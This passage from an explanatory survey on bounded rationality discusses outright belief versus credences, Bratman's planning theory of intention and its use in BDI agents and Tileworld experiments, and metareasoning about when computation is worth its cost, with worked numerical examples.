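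The drawback is that your credences become inconsistent. You treat it as certain that the match is in New York or Boston, so you would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. You would also sell $1 tickets on New York and Boston for 48 cents each. You lose 4 cents wherever the match is. Staffel argues that such losses stay small as long as people ignore only improbable things, and that people tend to give small risks more attention when a lot is at stake.

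The best reply on behalf of pseudo-conditionalization is Kinney's (2025) *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, which presents a computationally manageable version that relies on outright beliefs about which propositions influence which others. Suppose someone believes that her 30 questions fall into ten groups of three, and that no group has any bearing on another. She then needs only seven numbers for each group, or 70 in all, and if she rules out an answer in one group, she has to adjust at most seven of them. This large saving comes mainly from beliefs like "where the match is has nothing to do with when my bus leaves". The belief that the match is in New York or Boston saves effort only because she also has beliefs like that one.

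Others doubt that outright belief is what simplifies reasoning. Dinges (2021), in *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do*, argues that credences simplify reasoning at least as well. For instance, a person could ignore any possibility she gives a credence below 5%, which would exclude Los Angeles. Ross and Schroeder could answer that someone who automatically leaves Los Angeles out of her reasoning has the disposition they associate with belief. Palmira (2023), in *Reasoning Simplifying Attitudes*, argues that credences do not simplify reasoning, but that acceptance and imagination can do so as well as belief. If so, the lawyer who only accepts that her client is telling the truth saves as much effort as one who believes it, and the resource argument explains only why people need some way of taking things for granted.

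### A rule for turning credences into beliefs

Some philosophers have proposed exact rules for which outright beliefs should go with which credences. In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, a person may exclude some possibilities and believe that the truth lies among the rest only if that belief would remain more than 50% probable whatever she learnt that was consistent with it. When the number of possibilities is finite, this means that each possibility she keeps must be more probable than all the excluded ones put together.

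The belief that the match is in New York or Boston passes, since those cities each have a probability of 0.48 and Los Angeles has only 0.04. If you learnt that the match was not in New York, the probability of Boston would rise to 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 92%, so you could keep your belief. You could not rule out Boston along with Los Angeles and believe that the match is in New York, because New York's 0.48 is less than the other two cities' combined 0.52.

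The result of the test can change if you think about the question in more detail. Suppose each city has sixteen equally likely courts and you also wonder which court the match is on. Each court in New York or Boston now has a probability of 0.03, which is less than the 0.04 for Los Angeles as a whole. The belief now fails the test, although you are as confident about the city as before.

The test is easy for three cities. But it uses probabilities as its input, so it can't remove the need for them, and someone with 30 questions that look unrelated might still have to consider a billion combinations. The saving has to come later, when she uses the belief repeatedly. Suppose it takes 100 units of effort to work out what to believe, and each decision then takes 1 unit instead of 6. The belief saves effort overall if she uses it for more than 20 decisions. If she has to work it out again after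 every ten, using her credences takes less effort. Stability helps because she can keep the belief when she learns something consistent with it.

Staffel points out that Leitgeb says beliefs simplify reasoning but admits that people cannot realistically satisfy his theory's norms. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly propose a different rule, which excludes any answer that is too improbable compared with the most probable one. Staffel observes that neither framework is designed for reasoning that mixes beliefs with credences. The tennis problem requires this mixture, because you take for granted that the match is in one of two cities but are unsure which.

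### Beliefs that do not come from credences

These rules start with credences, but people may not have a stock of them. Weisberg's *Belief in Psyontology* (2020) surveys research in cognitive psychology and concludes that people have both all-or-nothing and graded beliefs, with neither kind more fundamental. When someone asks you for the capital of Iceland, you will be more confident of your answer if Reykjavik comes to mind easily, along with other facts about Iceland. This suggests that you work out your confidence when you remember the answer, instead of storing it. People's credences about other matters also seem to be unstable. If they consider separately whether they will buy a Volkswagen, a Porsche and so on, they tend to think it more likely that they will buy a car.

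If people store facts and work out their confidence only when they need it, outright belief may save effort in a simpler way. A person who remembers that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland can use this fact without assessing how sure she is of it, and she never has to reduce a large set of credences to a belief. However, Weisberg's evidence about confidence concerns memory, and people may form beliefs differently when they reason about something new.

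In *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989), the computer scientist Jon Doyle also distinguishes what an agent stores from what it works out. An agent with a finite memory can have unlimited beliefs if it stores some, which Doyle calls manifest, and constructs the others when it needs them. Doyle proposes that the agent chooses whichever set of conclusions has the highest expected utility, whereas many theories in artificial intelligence had assumed that the constructed beliefs follow logically from the manifest ones.

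Suppose an agent has stored that shops are open on weekdays, that today is a weekday, and that the bakery, which is a shop, is shut today. These can't all be true, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Doyle's agent could set aside the general rule for the bakery and still use it to conclude that the grocer is open. It could also ignore conclusions that would take too long to reach. But calculating expected utilities requires probabilities, which outright belief was supposed to let the agent avoid. Doyle replies that the agent need not compare the possible sets of beliefs, as long as it behaves as if it had chosen the best one. The theory therefore provides a standard for constructed beliefs, but an agent still needs a way to meet it that takes little computation.

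### Belief as the same answer every time

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts there is a separate state of outright belief to explain. He thinks beliefs vary in strength, as desires do. Every desire has some strength, so it would be confused to ask how strong and weak desires relate to desires with no strength at all.

Icard suggests that the brain may handle uncertainty by sampling, that is, by producing possibilities about as often as they are probable. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely would imagine rain about seven times out of ten, but would think of Paris every time she was asked for the capital of France. For Icard, what we ordinarily call belief may be this limiting case, in which sampling gives the same answer across a wide variety of contexts. On this view too, outright belief needs no separate justification if sampling is already a good use of resources.

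Sampling also makes it easy to ignore improbable things. If Renzo imagined ten possible journeys before each decision, the scanner would reject his ticket in at least one of them only about once in a thousand decisions. He would usually ignore that possibility without having to choose what to ignore or adjust any other credences. But Sarah would overlook the chance of a fatal mistake just as easily. If she imagined ten outcomes, there would be a 99% chance that her nephew was fine in all of them. To protect him, she would have to imagine dangerous outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Isaac Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* cites research showing that this can be the best way to sample when resources are limited.

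Sampling can also take more work than it seems. Davis considers someone who watches a shopper take a few steps and predicts the next by reasoning about which items the shopper wants. The observer could work through every combination of items, or she could imagine random shopping trips until one matches the steps she has seen, and note what happens next. Suppose there are five possibilities for each item, she has seen three steps, and one imagined trip in a hundred matches them.

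| Items wanted | Combinations to work through | Average random choices to get one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 700 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 1,200 |

With three items, sampling takes more steps than the exact calculation and yields only a single guess. With eight items, it takes far fewer steps. But if only one imagined trip in 10,000 matched what she had seen, sampling would take a hundred times as many random choices, while the exact calculation would take no longer. For some problems, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

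Davis therefore argues that limited agents can choose a representation that makes the problem easy, instead of approximating ideal calculations with probabilities. The observer could ignore what the shopper wants and remember only which step usually follows each sequence of steps. This would make prediction almost effortless, but she would have to remember a great many sequences and learn new ones for every shop. The best representation depends on the tasks she expects, how much she can remember and how much experience she can learn from.

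Ross and Schroeder compare a person who has outright beliefs with an ideal reasoner who uses credences for everything. Davis's argument gives some reason to compare her also with agents that represent uncertainty in other ways. An observer who has learnt that a particular shopper always goes from the bread to the milk has a useful belief about him, even if she never had any credences about what he wanted.

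## Intentions and partial plans

Someone who takes some facts for granted can also save effort in deciding what to do by treating some of her future actions as settled. Once she has decided to catch the nine o'clock train on Friday, she no longer has to compare the train with the coach each time she thinks about the trip. Philosophers call her state a future-directed intention. Some have tried to reduce it to a combination of belief and desire, such as wanting to catch the train and expecting to do so, but Michael Bratman treats it as a distinct state of mind.

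In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why we don't just "cross our bridges when we come to them". He answers that deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it in advance. He also thinks we need intentions to coordinate our activities with other people's and with our own later ones. The need to coordinate with other people may be a rival explanation of why we have intentions.

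### Planning everything or nothing

Suppose the trip involves ten decisions, and that any of four things, such as the train being late, might happen after each one. To plan for every contingency, the traveller would have to decide what to do in 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 situations, and she would meet only ten of them. At one second per situation, the planning would take her about four days. Savage called planning a whole life this way "preposterous", though he still thought it the proper subject of decision theory.

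She could instead decide nothing in advance and work out the best act whenever she has to act. But the best first act depends on what she would do afterwards, so to find it exactly she would have to go through the same 349,525 situations, and then through the remaining 87,381 again for her second decision. She would also have to do this on the platform while the train was leaving. Looking only one step ahead would be quick, but then she would see no point in buying a ticket on Monday for a train on Friday. Storing a Q-value for every act in every situation would avoid the calculation but take even more memory than the complete plan.

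Icard describes the partial plan as a middle course, in which an agent decides some of what it will do in advance and leaves the rest until later. Suppose the traveller settles the three main decisions on Monday, including what to do if things go wrong. She has to consider 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations. If she settles the other seven decisions as they come up, she has 28 things to decide in total instead of 349,525.

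A partial plan saves effort only if she can make the smaller decisions one at a time. Once she has chosen the train, the choice between a bus and a taxi to the station depends on little else. If that choice also affected which hotel she would want on Saturday, she would have to think about both together. She may also miss a better trip that a complete search would have found. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues treat this trade-off much as Icard's formula would, by subtracting a penalty for each mental operation from the expected utility of the finished plan.

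### What an intention does

One of Bratman's examples is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. When the time comes, the intention will normally make him go without a fresh decision. Until then, it poses the problem of how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can rule it out without considering its merits. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against price. He also doesn't keep asking whether to fly on Sunday, because an intention resists reconsideration unless something relevant changes.

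Bratman concludes that plans must meet two demands that desires do not. They must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent must work out the means in time to carry them out. If someone can't both spend Sunday afternoon with a friend and take the limousine, he can still want to do both, but he can't sensibly intend to do both.

In 2005 the philosopher Olivier Roy pointed out that an ideal agent's strategy already does much of what an intention does. A strategy specifies what to do in every situation, so one that includes catching the flight also includes getting to the airport. An ideal agent would not need to rule out options, because it would have nothing left to decide. It also would not need to resist reconsideration, because it could check its strategy again without using any resources and would get the same answer. Ruling out options and resisting reconsideration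 are useful only to an agent that leaves some matters open and uses up resources when it thinks.

Even in a tie, an ideal agent can keep to its choice without a separate commitment. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives the example of driving to San Francisco by either of two highways when nothing favors one over the other. The agent has to pick one, but after it has driven a few miles, going back to the other would take longer, so it already has a reason to stay on its route.

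### Bratman's creatures

Bratman's "Valuing and the Will" (2000) makes the planner one stage in a sequence of creatures like Grice's. The first creature has beliefs and desires and acts on whichever desire is strongest. It may act on a desire that it would have lost after a little thought, so Bratman adds the ability to reflect on desires and act on those that survive. A reflective creature may still decide everything at the last moment. To cross a desert, it would have to store water for several days and work out again each morning whether the crossing was worth preparing for. Bratman therefore adds planning, the step that depends most directly on limited resources.

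Later creatures have to deal with changes in their own desires. A planner might decide to drink one glass of wine at dinner and then, at dinner, prefer three. It does better if it also cares how it will look back on its choice. It can also have policies, which are plans for a kind of occasion, such as never drinking before driving. By the end of the sequence, the creature has policies about its own desires. A man who cannot stop wanting revenge might have a policy of giving that desire no weight when he decides how to treat a rival. Millgram compares such policies to the rules of a hiring committee, which might weigh an applicant's field heavily and ignore rank.

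Policies save effort because a creature can decide once for many occasions. But Bratman adds policies about desires for another reason, to explain what makes a desire or an action fully someone's own. According to the review of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that intentions help make someone the same person over time, so when her intentions control her desires, she is in control. The need to save effort doesn't explain this step, because a creature could save just as much with a fixed set of weights that it had never endorsed and didn't know it had.

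### A design for a planner

In 1988 Bratman and two researchers at SRI International, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* criticises earlier planning programs for assuming that the world would not change while they made their plans. The new agent stores beliefs, desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for getting things done. The paper illustrates the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has several jobs to do, the first of which is to fix a faulty display.

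- The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete a partial plan. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie assumes that this is the cause, forms an intention to replace the tube, and brings a new one.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in what the agent perceives. When Rosie arrives, it turns out that the contrast is off, so the analyser proposes turning it up.
- The compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans. Fixing the display by turning up the contrast conflicts with fixing it by replacing the tube, so the filter would normally discard this option.
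- The filter override runs alongside the compatibility filter and picks out options that deserve attention despite a conflict. Turning up the contrast is much cheaper than a new tube, so the override reopens the decision.
- Deliberation weighs the options that remain. Rosie drops the intention to replace the tube and adjusts the contrast.

Filtering saves work only if it takes much less effort than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do. They also allow for imperfect filters, which let through some incompatible options or block some compatible ones.

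Suppose Rosie comes across 100 unexpected options a week and takes ten minutes to weigh each one. Weighing them all would take 1,000 minutes. If filtering takes half a minute per option and leaves ten to weigh, the total is 150 minutes. The filter is then worth having unless the 90 discarded options would have saved more than 850 minutes of work.

The override is harder to design because reconsidering can prevent a mistake but can also waste time. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not, and they examine six cases.

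| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Would reconsidering change the plan? | Was this the right approach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Yes, to a much cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better | Yes | Yes | No, the weighing took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Yes | No | No |
| There is a spare tube, but it is worse | No | No | Yes |
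| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing is easy | No | Yes | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | No | Yes | Yes |

No override can get all such cases right. An agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because it could simply take the new option each time. A more cautious agent misses fewer opportunities but wastes more thought, and a bolder one does the reverse, so the designer has to choose a balance that suits the job. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing one, but if two tubes are nearly the same, Rosie should usually keep to the one it brought.

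### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a simulated world for testing such strategies. An agent moves around a grid, filling holes with tiles and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher chooses. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld. Its cautious agent made a new plan after every step, its bold agent finished each plan before making another, and an intermediate agent replanned after at most four steps. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time replanning for little benefit. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent did better because it noticed sooner when its plan had become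 useless. Agents also did better when they replanned in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger test with more varied tasks. Agents had to keep themselves fueled, could stockpile tiles, and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tried 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change in the environment, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and an agent took one tick to move one square. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

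The most committed agent had a higher average score than the cautious agent at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates, but never exceeded about 0.11 on a normalised score. The advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. In a slow world, the agent had few options to filter and plenty of time to think. As the pace increased, thinking made it miss more, but so did ignoring new opportunities. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate at which the cautious agent did better, perhaps because the tasks and filtering methods differed.

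All these agents made plans, and the experiments varied only how firmly the agents held to them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that plans should be stable than that an agent should have plans at all. Testing whether an agent should have plans would require a comparison with an agent that has none but is just as good at choosing its next move and has the same computing resources.

Later researchers tried to let an agent's degree of commitment vary with its situation. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, whose 2004 work Icard cites, treated whether to reconsider as a decision problem. In 2015, van Zee and Icard modelled the Tileworld as a sequential decision problem and compared several strategies for deciding when to reconsider. Icard reports that even very simple strategies can be optimal in such toy environments.

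Pollack and Ringuette's grid is much simpler than most environments where an agent might plan, so a rule that works there may not work elsewhere. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that existing rules that are detailed enough to use are either too specific to one task or too computationally demanding. It proposes that an agent should reconsider its intention whenever an option incompatible with it is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no computation to assess. Rosie could follow this rule by checking the price of a repair before considering its other merits. An option whose advantages were all hard to assess would never trigger reconsideration, however good it was.

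### Commitment in people

Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people commit to an intention when nothing requires them to. People played games in which they moved across a grid towards one of two equally desirable destinations. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed them off course and made the other destination the better choice. An agent that only maximised expected utility would have switched, but people tended to continue towards their original destination.

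The effort of changing direction could explain why people continued, but not why they avoided paths that kept both destinations open, since they did this before they had a course to stick to. Taking a path that leads to only one destination removes a later decision and makes a person's behaviour easier for others to predict, so the experiments don't show whether people commit themselves to save thought or to help others coordinate with them.

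Commitment can also be too strong. Eleanor Holton and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, had people repeatedly choose between persisting with a goal and abandoning their progress for a better alternative. People tended to persist too long. While they pursued a goal, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but remained sensitive to changes in the goal itself, much as if they had a compatibility filter. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were less committed and did better at the task. So people seem to have the disposition Bratman describes, but not always at a strength that suits the task.

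### Sticking to a plan when switching is better

A habit of sticking to plans may be useful overall and still lead to a bad choice in a particular case. *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (Hinchman, 2017) describes the puzzle this creates. Forming an intention seems to make it rational to follow through, even if you would abandon the intention if you reconsidered it when the time came. But what is rational for you at that time also seems like it should depend on how things look to you then.

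Bratman discusses someone who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets are more expensive than expected. Suppose reconsidering would take time and effort worth 3 units. If the concert is now the better option by 2 units, reconsidering would make him switch but leave him 1 unit worse off than if he had gone in. If it is better by 8 units, reconsidering would leave him 5 units better off. He usually can't tell which case he is in without reconsidering.

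Bratman observes that people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate, and rely on habits instead. He therefore proposes a two-tier assessment. We first judge a habit of reconsideration by how well it satisfies the person's rational desires in the long run, taking into account its effects on coordination. If the habit is good enough and the person formed the intention reasonably, he can reasonably follow the habit and act on the intention. This can be true even if he would have changed his mind after reconsidering.

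The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had criticised a similar view in ethics, that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose I keep promises only because the rule has good consequences, and I can see that breaking this particular promise would do more good. Smart called keeping the promise in that case "superstitious rule-worship". Similarly, someone who values a habit only for its results seems to have no reason to follow it when he can see that the result will be bad.

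Bratman accepts this objection and restricts his theory. If it is obvious to the theatregoer that he would gain by reconsidering, and he has no special reason to distrust his judgement, he has to reconsider. The habit can justify not looking for a better option, but not ignoring one he has already seen. It still saves effort in most ordinary cases, where a better option isn't obvious until one has thought about it.

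The philosopher Edward McClennen wanted a stronger commitment, and used a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to argue for it. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon and are capable of drinking it. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. You will receive the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can form the intention and get the money. McClennen thought you should be a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks.

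Bratman replies that in the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking can only make you sick. In a later exchange, DeHelian and McClennen argue that their view does not rely on a person blindly following a useful habit, and that it also reduces Smart's problem. McClennen treats planning as coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. On this view, the resolute chooser judges the plan as a whole, and even in the afternoon is better off under it than someone who could not carry it out and so never got the money. Bratman considers this comparison irrelevant by then, because the money is already in the bank and the only choice left is whether to drink and get sick.

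Bratman allows that resolute choice might be right for a machine. An engineer who builds a planner can choose whichever policy has the best results over the machine's lifetime, without having to justify each act to the machine. Similarly, Grice's genitor could make a creature stubborn because stubborn creatures do better on average, but that average would not give the creature a reason to keep to a plan it could see was bad. DeHelian and McClennen deny that their view requires different standards for people and machines.

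### Does intention need its own norms?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any special requirement to keep one's intentions consistent. Suppose a man intends to be in Leeds at noon on Friday and also intends to be in Bristol then. He will fail to do at least one, and any preparation for it will be wasted. These consequences give him good reason to give up one of the intentions, without any further rule that intentions should be consistent. Kolodny suggests that such a rule would express a concern for "psychic tidiness".

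Sergio Tenenbaum is also sceptical about special norms for future-directed intentions. He thinks the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends can explain what those norms were meant to explain. Someone writing a book can take almost any particular day off and still finish it, but she won't finish if she takes every day off. In that case, her mistake is pursuing an end without doing enough to achieve it. If this is right, we don't need a separate rule against changing one's mind to explain why she should keep working.

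Both arguments are compatible with the claim that intentions save resources. An agent could benefit from a filter and a reluctance to reconsider even if lacking them were not irrational, just as a good memory is useful but a poor one is not irrational. But the arguments do show that a disposition's usefulness is not enough to make it a rational requirement. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why the norms have force in a particular case, so he also appeals to the value of governing one's own life.

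Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. He cannot rank family loyalty against the cause. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But his decisions do not fit together over time as they would if he had followed through on the first.

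Bratman compares following through on a plan to acting with someone else. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and they make detailed plans that fit together. Similarly, someone who prepares answers in the morning for an evening interview intends to use them later, and during the interview she intends to follow her earlier plan. The parallel is only partial, because during the interview she cannot influence what she did that morning. Bratman still thinks it shows why this unity between earlier and later intentions matters to people and is more than tidiness.

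### Temptation

Temptation is a harder case, because the person's judgement changes. Someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. At the party she thinks it would be better to have several, though she knows she will regret it the next day. Icard notes that many tempting desires are generally good to have, and that desires for rich food and rest were probably more useful to our ancestors than they are to us.

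Richard Holton advises arranging things so that the question of reconsidering doesn't seriously arise. Suppose someone who has made a resolution has a 10% chance of giving in each time she reconsiders it. If she reconsiders twice during an evening, her chance of keeping the resolution is 81%, but if she reconsiders twenty times, it is only 12%. A firm policy of not reconsidering would protect her, but it would also keep her to resolutions she had good reason to drop.

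Bratman asks what she should do if she reconsiders. If she drinks more, she abandons her plan, and if she stops at one, she seems to act against her present judgement. Either way, she appears not to be governing herself. He answers that she may also care about governing her life over time. If she cares enough about this, she also values keeping her resolution while she is at the party, and her judgement can shift back towards having one drink. Bratman admits that other concerns may outweigh this one, in which case his argument gives her no reason to stop at one. The argument also no longer rests on saving resources, since she has already done the thinking that the resolution might have saved her.

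Millgram questions whether people should have this kind of unity over a whole life. He argues that people specialise deeply in one activity and later move on to another, with different standards for what matters. A violinist who becomes a surgeon, for example, may have to give up her old standards as well as her old plans. On Bratman's account, lasting policies about what to count as a reason unify a person's life. But someone who is completely wrong about what matters can't find this out by consulting those policies.

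## Deciding when and how to think

Deciding whether to reconsider a plan is one case of the more general problem of how to allocate thinking. An agent may be able to act on habit, follow a rule of thumb, look a few steps ahead or work a problem through in detail. All of these use the same limited time and energy, so the agent needs some way to choose among them. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Metareasoning, a part of metacognition, is reasoning about which thinking to do and when to stop.

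In the simplest case, which some philosophers call Hamlet's problem, the agent can only act now or think first. Icard supposes that it has a default act, δ, which it would perform without further thought, and a way of deliberating, π, that might lead to something better. Then

Value of computation = (U(π) − U(δ)) − C(π)

The part in brackets is the expected gain over the default act, and C(π) is the value of the resources used in deliberating. The agent should think first if the value of computation is positive. Suppose a driver reaches a junction. Her usual road is worth 5, and stopping to study the map would lead her to a route worth 8 on average. Stopping uses resources worth 2. The value of computation is 8 − 5 − 2 = 1, so she should stop and study the map.

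If her usual road were already worth 7, the value would be −1, even though the map would be just as informative. As with Rosie's repairs, thinking helps her only if it might change what she does.

### Whether to ask

The driver also has to work out whether the map is worth studying. Suppose this takes effort worth 1.5. If she then studies the map, she ends up with 8 − 2 − 1.5 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 she would have had by taking her usual road without considering the map. Once she has made this effort, studying the map is still better than driving on, which would leave her with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. She would have done best to study the map straight away, for a total of 8 − 2 = 6.

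Asking whether to study the map is worthwhile only if the answer varies from trip to trip. Suppose that on half her trips the map shows a route worth 11, and on the other half it shows nothing better than her usual road. Studying it every time still gives her 6 on average. If she asked first and studied the map only when it would help, she would average 7 minus the effort of asking, so asking is worth at most 1 unit of effort. She should ask if it takes 0.5 units, but if it takes 1.5 she should just study the map every time.

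To know that, she could first work out whether to ask, but this takes effort too, and so does deciding whether to work it out. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, his options are sums of money. At the next level, they include ways of deciding on a sum, and at the level above that, ways of choosing among those ways. Each argument for adding a level also supports adding another, so if he had to settle every level before acting, he would never save anything.

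One reply is that the theorist can make the comparison from outside. In the driver's original problem, the theorist ranks three programs: take the usual road (5), study the map without asking (6), and ask before studying the map (4.5). The effort of asking is included in the resources the third program uses, so no further level remains to be assessed. This ends the regress for the theorist, but it doesn't help the driver choose. Icard accepts that an agent can't in general find its best program by deliberating. Once it begins to deliberate, it has ruled out every program that starts differently, such as driving on without thinking.

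Something else then has to find a good program, and a designer can do this in advance. Horvitz proposed examining methods of inference both while engineers build a system and while it runs. As with settling an outright belief, this work can be worth a lot of effort if the agent uses the result often enough. Natural selection can also find good programs, although it does so by eliminating animals that think for too long or not long enough.

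An agent can also learn a rule from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) summarises a model that Lieder and Griffiths published in 2017, in which a person learns to predict which strategy will work best on each type of problem. The person never calculates the value of computation from first principles, but makes some bad choices while learning the rule.

People can also adopt methods that others have worked out. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are always enough to solve it, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using between a few dozen and a few hundred memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet. They follow the method without asking each time whether a better one exists.

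Thorstad describes proofs by economists that the regress of decision problems approaches a limit, and others that the choice eventually stays the same however many levels one adds. These results need strong assumptions. In one case, a solution exists only if the way of deliberating recommends the same act whatever the evidence. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and doing something satisfactory. Thorstad objects that an act chosen without further thought may not be satisfactory, and that a person who settles for a good enough act still has to decide what counts as good enough.

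Thorstad judges each level separately, so whether it is rational to save a certain sum is a different question from whether it was rational to choose that sum by a rule of thumb. People face only the first few levels because they have no real options at the higher ones, and where they do have options, the best may be to do nothing. This explains how every level can have a rational answer, but a derivation from resources must also account for the total across levels. The driver was right to study the map once she had asked, yet she still finished with less than if she had never thought about it.

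### Computations as actions

The remaining reply is to roughly estimate the value of thinking, using a method that takes little work. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision, like an action in the world. At any moment, the agent can either compute further or stop and take the action that currently looks best.

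Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, state this as a sequential decision problem. The state is the list of results the agent has computed so far. Each computation costs c, and stopping earns the expected utility of the best-looking act. If the agent performs N computations and μᵢ is its final estimate of the value of act i, its score is the average of

max μᵢ − cN

Deciding when and how to think has the same form as a bird's search for seeds, except that the agent is searching its own thoughts. Finding the exact best policy can take more work than the original decision. Russell and Wefald therefore use the myopic, or single-step, approximation, which evaluates each computation as if it were the last one the agent could perform.

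An example adapted from Hay and colleagues shows how it works and where it goes wrong. A climber can take a familiar route, which gets him to the top half the time, or a new one, which would get him there either a third or two thirds of the time. He considers those two rates equally likely. Reaching the top is worth 100, so both routes currently have an expected value of 50. He can also imagine climbing the new route. Each imagined climb has the same chance of success as a real one and reduces his total by 0.5.

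If the first imagined climb succeeds, the new route is worth 55.6 to him. If it fails, the new route is worth 44.4, and he will take the familiar one for 50. The average of 55.6 and 50 is 52.8, so the first imagined climb gains him 2.8, well above the 0.5 it takes.

Now suppose it succeeded. If he imagines another climb and it fails, the new route is worth 50 again, the same as the familiar one. The myopic climber stops because no single further result can give him a reason to switch, but two failures in a row would. The best policy is to keep imagining climbs until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

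| How the climber decides | Average number of imagined climbs | Average net result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without thinking | 0 | 50.0 |
| Single-step approximation | 1 | 52.3 |
| Best policy | 3.6 | 53.2 |

The approximation obtains about 70% of the available gain. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so it may stop too early but never too late. It often stops too early because changing a decision tends to take several computations.

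They also show that an agent can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. The climber's successes and failures may keep cancelling out, and each time they do, he is back where he began and has the same reason to continue, so there is no limit to how long he might go on. On average, though, the best policy can't perform more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each one. If knowing everything would be worth 10 units and each computation costs 0.5, the average is at most 20.

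Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but it worked well in a program for the board game Othello. The program chose which lines of play to examine by their estimated value. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position, so the difference in performance came from how they allocated their search.

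Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and Russell and Wefald had to prove several theorems to keep that amount small. The program also never checks whether a particular estimate is worth making. Its designers decided that in advance, so the approximation alone does not stop the regress.

### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine is an example of an agent whose designer settles everything in advance. The machine scans the address on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. It can run several recognition networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It has to act before the next letter arrives, or the letters will jam. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine acts on the best answer it has.

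If letters always arrive at the same interval, the best program is, as before, the most accurate network that finishes in time. That choice is risky when the interval is uncertain. Suppose a fast network takes 1 second and is right 40% of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80% of the time. The table shows the proportion of letters that reach the right bin, counting a letter with no answer as a failure.

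| Program | Next letter always after 5 seconds | Next letter equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Slow network only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fast network, then slow | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Running the fast network first is a mistake when the interval is certain, because the slow one then finishes a second too late, but it provides a fallback answer when the interval is uncertain. Even then, a sequence isn't always better than a single procedure. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their formula with three procedures that have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time up to 10 seconds, running all three in that order has an expected quality of 0.25, the same as running the middle one alone.

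They prove that there is always a best sequence that runs the procedures in order of increasing quality. The machine can therefore keep its latest answer and discard the one before. It doesn't have to compare answers, estimate the time remaining or know how reliable its networks are.

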